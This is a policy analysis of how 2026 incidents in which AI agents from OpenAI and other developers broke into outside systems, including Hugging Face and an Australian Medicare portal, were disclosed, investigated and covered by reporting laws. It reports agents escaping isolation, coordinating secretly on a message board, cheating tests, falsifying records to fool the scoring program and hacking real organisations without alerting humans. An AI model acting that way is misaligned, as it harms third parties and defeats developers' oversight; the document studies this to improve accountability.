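The Act separates learning from punishment more clearly than the American system did in the Cruise case, where NHTSA both investigated the crash and could fine the company. British inspectors investigate, while other officials can suspend a vehicle's authorisation or penalise the company. The Act also makes it a crime for the companies it regulates to give false safety information or withhold it, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. A company in Cruise's position could therefore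 speak to an inspector whose purpose was not to assign blame, but its managers would know they could be prosecuted for leaving out the dragging.

The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether companies will be more candid with these inspectors than Cruise was with NHTSA.

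## How the AI incidents of 2026 were disclosed and investigated

When AI agents began breaking into outside computer systems in 2026, no accident board was responsible for finding out why. The public learned mostly what victims noticed and what developers chose to disclose. Britain, by contrast, had decided how to investigate automated vehicles before it had many of them.

The two best-documented cases both involve OpenAI. In June, one of its agents broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI discovered the break-in two months later. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

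| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| Who first noticed | Hugging Face | OpenAI, while reviewing old test and training runs |
| OpenAI linked its agents to it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told those affected | 20 July | 10 September |
| Security authorities learned | No later than 21 July | 15 September |
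| Public learned of the break-in | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 23 September, from the prime minister |
| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July, from OpenAI | 23 September, from the prime minister |
| Who investigated | Hugging Face, OpenAI and its advisers, METR and Redwood, several US authorities | OpenAI, the agency that runs Medicare, a government task force, a parliamentary committee |

Smalley and Greig (2026) note in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI confirmed its role in the Hugging Face breach five days after Hugging Face disclosed it. That gap overstates how long OpenAI took to confess, since by its own account it made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day. The bigger problem is that for a week OpenAI did not know its agents had broken into another company. On 17 July it contacted Hugging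 Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data were safe.

OpenAI also had little choice but to admit its role. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. In the Medicare case, nobody else was investigating, and OpenAI took four weeks to tell anyone. The economic models predict this pattern, because concealment is riskier when exposure is likely. But two cases can't establish it, and the Hugging Face break-in was also much larger, which gave OpenAI more reason to hurry.

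### What OpenAI missed

Most of what the public knows about the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. In May, agents in training began leaving one another messages on an internal server that existed only to supply them with software. By the end of the month, some had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team had noticed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The on-call responders advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

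The server crashed on 4 July, and the next day responders found signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline, closed the gaps they had found and brought up a rebuilt version. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Fischhoff's experiments are a reason not to call all of them obvious. An alarm during a test of hacking skills may well look routine, and OpenAI presumably had other alarms that came to nothing. The response to the 5 July discovery is harder to excuse. Responders treated it as a software flaw and fixed it, but they don't seem to have asked what the agents would try next. The leaders in charge of incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating with one another.

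One of OpenAI's remedies is its own severity threshold. It is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a set response for each level of severity, and it plans to decide in advance who can halt a test. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents reached Hugging Face's systems. That is plausible, but it is much easier to catch a failure that OpenAI has already studied than a new one.

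### The outside review

On 29 July OpenAI agreed terms with METR for an outside review. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day that OpenAI published its report. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

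| | What the terms allowed |
|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, chosen by OpenAI. Nearly all the evidence dates from 7 July or later |
| Questions | Seven: which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself contributed |
| Out of scope | The earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, its safeguards, its investigation and its planned fixes |
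| Access | Agents' transcripts and messages, and conversations with nine researchers. No direct access to OpenAI's systems or to the model mainly responsible |
| Publication | METR could describe the scope and terms in outline. OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public |

The review was originally planned as two days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August. On the last visit it gave them a much broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. METR says it revised and expanded its report significantly each time. If the review had ended on schedule, the public report would have been based on just over a fifth of those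 transcripts.

The investigators could not query the model that did most of the damage, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had attacked another company, but it also prevented outsiders from rerunning the test with one condition changed, which is the usual way to find out which condition mattered.

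Three people had six days to review the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model processes), far more than they could read. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, where it ran about 5 per cent of the agents. These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and in one case did not make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive.

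METR had to rely on Sol for much of its analysis, whereas the NTSB keeps a manufacturer's engineers out of its own. METR said the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, which seems right. It noticed no deliberate lies in Sol's analysis but said it might not have caught them. Having another company's model repeat the analysis would at least have shown where the two models disagreed.

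### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Roughly 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents recognised that this went beyond their task, and a few expressed ethical doubts, but those doubts very rarely stopped them, and no agent tried to alert a human.

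At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained false records of what an agent had done. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests of a technique, mostly aimed at deceiving the program that scored the agents' work rather than people. Still, they present investigators with a new difficulty, since an airliner cannot alter its own flight recorder. METR looked for subtler tampering and found none, but it could not rule it out, and it lacked records of a little under 10 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

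The review also corrected OpenAI's first account of why the agents attacked. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents had broken in to obtain solutions to the test. METR found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers for any task. They attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that it would not detect their cheating. A developer that believed the first account might focus on keeping test answers away from its agents, which would do little to stop agents that could already produce them.

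OpenAI's report covers what METR's terms excluded. Without it, outsiders would know little about the warnings from May to July, or about how OpenAI eventually discovered what had happened. The alarm that led to the discovery, on 19 July, concerned agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, not Hugging Face. The agents went on to read passwords and keys stored there. OpenAI also described how agents had used accounts belonging to customers of other companies.

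Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that OpenAI's report on the attack left out the exact prompt researchers had given the agents and contained less technical evidence than Hugging Face's own post-mortem from July. METR supplied a little of the missing detail by confirming that the instructions told agents to solve each task only in the intended way, and by printing extracts from their reasoning. OpenAI limited METR to thirty verbatim extracts, so METR paraphrased others from the more than 100 in its private report.

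The two reports agree that impossible tasks helped cause the trouble. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken into in the intended way, and METR found that agents stuck on such tasks usually started the cheating. According to Forlini, OpenAI calculated that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22 per cent. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two investigations were independent, because METR worked from OpenAI's data and OpenAI drew on METR's work. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

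METR's terms did not cover OpenAI's decisions to continue the test on 27 June and to restart testing on 7 July. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of what its staff knew at the time. In the Potomac case, by contrast, the NTSB could examine the FAA's decisions.

### Was the review independent?

The review's independence is easy to dispute. OpenAI chose the reviewers and the dates, agreed to the questions and added one of its own. It held all the evidence and could remove text from the report. It also suggested changes to the report's structure, emphasis and tone, some of which METR made. The review also allowed OpenAI to say publicly that outsiders had examined the incident.

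METR itself supplied some of the best evidence for this charge. It explains in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it knew a tough report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims. Few reviewers would admit this much. The admission helps readers discount the report sensibly, although they can't tell from it which sentences to discount.

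Like the auditors in Gujarat, METR depends on being invited back. Refusing payment removes one reason to please the company and leaves the other.

The report is, however, unflattering to OpenAI. It made the incident look larger and stranger than OpenAI's first statement had, and it contradicted OpenAI about the motive. OpenAI also gave the investigators more access when they complained of gaps. In a summary of the work for Redwood, Greenblatt (2026) joined METR in calling it an excellent precedent.

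The charge seems right about the review's scope but much weaker about its findings. There is no sign that OpenAI distorted METR's conclusions about the agents. But OpenAI kept its own conduct out of the review, and even an honest reviewer can leave the most embarrassing questions unexamined if the terms exclude them. The terms left out three questions METR had earlier proposed for such reviews: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether agents would do worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

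### How Australia found out

The Medicare break-in did much less damage. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, but the delay angered Australians.

The public learned of the break-in 97 days after it happened. It went undetected for up to 55 days. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before it told the Australian government, and the government knew for another 13 before Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York. Better monitoring could have cut the delay by more than half, while prompt notice from OpenAI would have cut it by less than a third.

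OpenAI gave notice by emailing an inbox for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts what happened next, using documents that the government tabled in parliament in November. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked the inbox once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear until nine days after the email. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Guardian reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

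The documents also show that Australian government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. Victims, like developers, may want to control when the news comes out, particularly if the victim is a government whose website had a security flaw. This is one reason not to leave publication to the developer and the victim alone.

OpenAI apologised in writing on 29 September. It said it had waited because it wanted to give the government a full account, but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in person to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the lesson was that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Pearlman (2026) notes in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined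 to appear.

Kwon also promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately, keep them updated, and search its agents' activity back to November 2025. These promises are easy to check if OpenAI publishes the date it found each new incident and the date it told the victim. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Albanese said the company had been constructive and open since the breach came to light. He had reason to be gracious, because his government wants investment from AI companies.

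Before turning to the Medicare portal, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI decided that the agent's activity there did not meet its criterion for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access". If both descriptions refer to the same activity, OpenAI decided that a near miss did not meet the criterion because the attempt had failed. An investigator studying the agent's behavior would be about as interested in that attempt as in the one involving the Medicare portal.

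### Other developers

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. Smalley and Greig report that Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, which it has not named. By 9 September it had disclosed four such cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that month, explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

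Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. This suggests candour, since the company could have blamed the configuration error alone. Anthropic also found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. That finding is more convenient for the company, so readers have less reason to accept it without an outside check.

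Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Sydney hearing that the company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems, had found none, and would have reported any such breach within days. A developer with no such breach to report risks nothing by promising this. Anthropic's handling of the four break-ins and of the visa applications that its model filed on a real State Department website would be a better test, if the company published when it discovered each incident and when it told those affected.

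The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and CNN had reported a similar case at Meta the month before. Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. So at least four leading developers had made similar mistakes within a few months. Under a system like aviation's, the first thorough report might have warned the other developers, but in 2026 much of the activity had already happened by the time anyone published anything.

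### What candour achieved

Voluntary disclosure led to some learning. OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had exploited to the maker of the server software and helped test the fixes, which should protect other companies that use the same product. OpenAI also blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and shut down the model mainly responsible.

The most useful result was that OpenAI began searching its earlier runs for other incidents. It found the Medicare break-in only because the Hugging Face case had prompted this search. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search and had notified over 100 organisations of incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). This counts against the fear that firms under scrutiny only learn to avoid looking for incidents. However, OpenAI is one firm, and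 it has the money to have AI models read through 50 petabytes of records. A smaller developer might decide that it could not afford a similar search.

OpenAI's disclosures may not have been entirely voluntary, since Hugging Face had published first and put pressure on it to respond. Fortune (2026) reported that within days AI executives were demanding more details, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident. If California's allegation of stonewalling is true, OpenAI was publishing long technical reports while withholding other information from people who could punish it, and the reports would look more like defensive disclosure than they do now.

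OpenAI was also inconsistent about disclosing incidents. On 7 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company had stayed quiet for weeks about agents that had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. The events closely resembled those that led to the Hugging Face attack, so an earlier warning could have helped other developers.

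### The cases nobody disclosed

Disclosed cases don't show how many incidents went undisclosed. An incident becomes public only if the victim notices it, or if the developer finds it and decides to disclose it. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. A developer that never searches its records will have nothing to disclose, so the most careful developer could rank worst by number of admitted incidents.

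Two independent lists of break-ins would allow a rough estimate of the total. Suppose a developer finds 50 break-ins in its records, a group of possible victims finds 20 in its own systems, and ten appear on both lists. The group has found ten of the developer's 50, or one in five. If it found the same share of all break-ins, its 20 are a fifth of the total, which would be about 100. The two lists together contain 60, so about 40 would remain undiscovered. The true number would be higher if both searches tend to find the same conspicuous cases.

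Nobody could do this calculation for 2026, because the developers have not published full lists. An organisation can add a break-in to an independent list only if it finds the break-in by searching its own systems before the developer tells it. Services Australia learned of its break-in from the developer's email, so that case would not count.

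## Current AI reporting rules, tested on the 2026 incidents

OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about incidents in its records, mostly by choice. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out and hacked someone else. After Google's Gemini broke into three companies, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and only did so when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

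Mandatory reporting is new everywhere. In July 2025, only China and the EU required it for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that define a reportable incident in nearly the same way.

### What companies must report

AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an archived copy of the Californian law, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

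1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if a frontier model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The model must also be helping with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime largely unsupervised.
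3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

Only the fourth clause can apply when nobody has been harmed, and it is also the only one that excludes some testing. All four can cover unreleased models, because the law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it.

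New York's version is the RAISE Act, whose final text is in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The governor signed the bill in March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

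The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers events that directly or indirectly lead to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

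An incident is reportable only if harm has happened, but the harm need not be physical. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list of reportable incidents. It gives developers two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

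The voluntary October 2026 guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA has the broadest threshold because it covers control incidents and near-misses even when no one is harmed.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | Duty to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | None, but the office must review reports |
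| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | None, but the office must review reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 | None, but both must review reports |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No automatic publication | None, but the AI Office may demand information |
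| EU code of practice | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days | Same | Same | Same |
| US agencies' guidance | Control incident or near-miss | None in law | None in law | None in law | None in law |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

None of these rules creates a public review. Officials in the three states must read the reports, but they don't have to find out what happened or publish what they learn about a particular case. If the pharmacy developer reported the incident involving its live passwords, the other four developers might learn a year later only that there had been one loss-of-control incident.

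### How little a report can say

The states require only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" describing it, though the reporting form must also ask whether the model was in internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. A developer could therefore probably tell these states very little without breaking the law. Even under a stricter rule, which required an update on the tenth day, Cruise left the dragging out of its first crash report. New York's office can make rules requiring more information after an incident, and it would be well worth doing so.

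The deadlines also start at different points. California's starts when a critical safety incident is discovered, so a company might argue that it had not discovered one until its lawyers decided the event qualified. Illinois's starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. New York's law refers to both a determination and a reasonable belief, but doesn't specify which one starts the deadline if they fall on different days.

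The European Commission has published a template for incident reports, and filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Both measures are meant to make reporting less frightening and should help a little, but a plaintiff's lawyer would be more interested in the facts in a report than in whether it counted as an admission.

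### Three incidents, clause by clause

The table below applies each clause to the Hugging Face break-in, the Medicare break-in, and the Medicare agent's earlier failed attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (the near miss). The answers are based on public information.

| Clause | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State laws** | | | |
| Weights accessed, causing death or injury | No | No | No |
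| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Almost certainly not | No | No |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt | No, because nobody was hurt | No |
| Deceiving the developer to subvert controls | Arguable | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| **EU AI Act** | | | |
| Death or serious harm to health | No | No | No |
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Probably not | No | No |
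| Breach of fundamental-rights rules | Arguable, depending on whose data the agents exposed | Unlikely, with no sign that the agent reached patients' records | No |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Arguable | Unlikely | No |
| **EU code of practice** | | | |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Yes | Arguable | No |
| **US agencies' guidance** | | | |
| Control incident | Yes | Yes | Only if the attempt itself breached the agent's limits |
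| Control near-miss | Already an incident | Already an incident | Probably |

Under the state laws, the only close question is whether the Hugging Face agents deceived their developer. The exclusion for testing probably doesn't apply, because ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking, wasn't designed to make agents deceive OpenAI. But METR found that the agents' false records were mostly meant to fool the program that scored their work, and whether that amounts to subverting OpenAI's monitoring is debatable. The behaviour would also have to show a materially higher risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. An attack by roughly 700 agents on another company might well show that, but a developer could deny it in good faith.

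California's officials concluded that the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. That is a reasonable reading of the law, but a poor result for one intended partly to warn the state about loss of control. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition.

The narrow definition was deliberate. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes that legislators made to satisfy the bill's opponents, including one that limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that "actually result in harm". New York's legislature passed a broader definition in June 2025. It covered a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face break-in would have been much more likely to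 qualify under that definition, but New York replaced it before it took effect.

The pharmacy case would probably meet the third clause if cancelling real insulin orders counts as a loss of control, but only because a patient was injured.

Even a broader definition would not have ensured that Australia heard about the Medicare break-in sooner. OpenAI had linked its agent to the break-in by 12 August, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to California's emergency office. The law lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. It doesn't mention foreign governments or require anyone to tell the victim.

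### Did European law cover the break-in?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. One dispute is over whether the harm qualified. Fischer and Presta say the attack arguably fell outside the EU AI Act because it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. They cite a Lawfare article for this view, but that article, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), concludes that the incident was reportable, though future ones may not be. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

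The other dispute is over whether the Act covers models still in testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. In *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, Zhang Ying argues that this creates a structural gap, since the models that escaped in 2026 were in internal testing. The voluntary code of practice does expect developers to manage risks before release, but it can't extend the law.

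The exclusion may matter less for Hugging Face than for the next case. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes only one of the two models involved as unreleased. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran about 5 per cent of the agents. If the duty to report depended on those agents, OpenAI could have avoided that duty by running the whole test on the unreleased model, which would not have made the incident any safer.

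This uncertainty affected reporting in a second case. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

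### What the AI Office has done

In August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. On 29 August the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the office had sent developers requests for information. According to Zhang, more than 30 developers received them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office sent requests to the two companies after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The requests concern the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. In October Virkkunen said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

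Virkkunen described a request for information, which may or may not lead to a finding that someone broke the law. Constantin (2026) goes further in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, describing the office as investigating both companies, and Fischer and Presta say it has opened an investigation. The request has more force than METR's review had, because the Commission can fine a company that ignores it or gives a misleading answer. But the office is an enforcer and has no duty to publish an account of what went wrong. At the end of November it was still unclear whether the Act had required OpenAI to report the break-in.

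### The case for a narrow threshold

A company can tell whether someone has died more easily than whether an event "materially increased" a risk. A reporting duty triggered by injury is therefore clearer, and a regulator can enforce it without a long argument about what might have happened. It also produces fewer false alarms. If every uninstructed action that crossed a boundary were reportable, a developer running millions of agents might send thousands of trivial reports, and officials could miss the important one. The NTSB's appendix of uncompleted investigations shows that work can go unfinished when a legal duty covers more cases than the staff can handle.

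The burden of reporting also matters, though more for small developers than for large ones. California's law applies its heaviest duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for which filing a short form would be a small burden.

A narrow threshold, however, misses most of the cases other developers could learn from. In 2026, agents from at least four leading developers broke into real systems, and the state laws may not have required a report on any of the break-ins. California's first yearly summary, due in January 2027, could therefore show few incidents or none after the most eventful year on record. A legislator who read only that summary might conclude that AI agents were under control.

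A narrow threshold is much easier to justify for investigations than for reports. A full investigation can take months of scarce expert time, so it makes sense to limit the number. A short report takes little work, and officials can group similar ones together. The state laws don't require investigations, but they set the reporting threshold as narrowly as one might for a full investigation.

The number of reports could still become a problem if AI agents write them, since a company could then hide the facts among them with almost no effort. That is a reason to require a standard format and let developers summarise minor events in batches, but not a good reason to leave out the Hugging Face break-in.

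### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US has already tried a review board for computer failures, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered it in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in February 2022. Its part-time members came from government and from technology and security companies.

The order required the homeland security secretary to convene the board after any cyber incident serious enough that the government set up a special group to coordinate its response. The president or the secretary could also convene it at any other time. The first trigger was mandatory, but only once officials had decided to set up the group.

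The order also required the board to start by reviewing the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update to the company's network software and used it to get into several federal agencies. The board never carried out that review, so an explicit presidential order was evidently not enough to make it happen. The department instead assigned the board a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and an official later explained that others had already studied SolarWinds closely. This is a weak reason, because those studies did not establish what Microsoft knew beforehand about the weakness the hackers exploited in its products.

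The board completed three reports:

| Published | Subject |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | The flaw in Log4j |
| August 2023 | Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers |
| April 2024 | Chinese hackers' theft of US officials' email from Microsoft's systems |

The third report is the best evidence in the board's favour. It concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the hackers obtained a crucial digital key, and corrected it only after the board repeatedly asked about it. The company later accepted responsibility for the problems the report identified and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. This shows that a public review can change the firm under review, at least when that firm is embarrassed and its largest customer is the government. The case doesn't show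 whether other cloud companies changed.

The board could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents. Microsoft cooperated, but a company with more to hide might have refused. The Biden administration asked Congress to make the board permanent and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did neither.

That left the board easy to abolish, whereas abolishing the NTSB would require Congress to change the law. In January 2025, on the first day of the new Trump administration, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board's. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into US telephone companies, and never published a report on it.

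### Bills before Congress

On 18 November 2026 DiMolfetta reported that a bipartisan bill, introduced amid a series of technology outages, would create a cyber and AI review board. Its sponsors also propose safeguards for federal AI agents and closer coordination between technology companies and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. Creating the board by law would make it harder to abolish than its predecessor. To improve on that board in other ways, it would need the power to demand logs and testimony, and a trigger for reviews that the department in charge couldn't ignore.

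Other bills deal with reporting or control over models. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner, covers incidents in the most detail. It defines a safety incident as an event that materially increases the risk that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment. That would cover the Hugging Face break-in and probably some near misses. NIST, the federal standards institute, would run a public database of incidents and identify the causes of each.

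But reporting under Warner's bill would be voluntary. NIST could add incidents from press coverage, but it would have no new power to demand a developer's logs, and it would have to consult the developer before publishing anything about a safety incident. The states require reporting only for a narrow set of incidents, and Warner's broader definition comes with no duty to report, so neither approach would have required OpenAI to disclose the Medicare break-in.

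The bill is stricter about releases. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it, or face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The bill would also create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board to develop evaluations and best practices, but the board would not investigate incidents.

Two House proposals would make reporting mandatory. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) describes one from June that covers serious safety failures and cybersecurity breaches. In July, days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), it would require reports and let the Department of Homeland Security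 order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. A shutdown order could stop an attack but wouldn't explain it. A company that expected its report to lead to a shutdown would also have a strong reason to classify the event as minor.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a broad discussion draft in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). They later introduced one part of it as a bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Its law bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants did in Gujarat.

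A federal law could also remove state reporting duties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. If it overrode the state reporting rules without replacing them, officials would hear about fewer incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged Senate leaders that month to let states go beyond any federal standard. They also wrote that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models.

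Democrats won both chambers in November (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*), but the old Congress sits until early January. Any of these bills not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reported on 2 December that House Democrats, the new majority, planned to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws. The main federal law against hacking is difficult to enforce when an AI agent breaks into a computer on its own. The law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed the computer without permission, and prosecutors may be unable to find a person who intended it.

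## A threshold-triggered review for AI

A law could create a review board and still leave open which events the board must investigate, who pays for it, and what evidence survives until it arrives. Two proposals from the summer of 2026 address parts of this. GovAI recommended in September that governments:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
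3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. pilot safe harbours for developers that report early and candidly
7. make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

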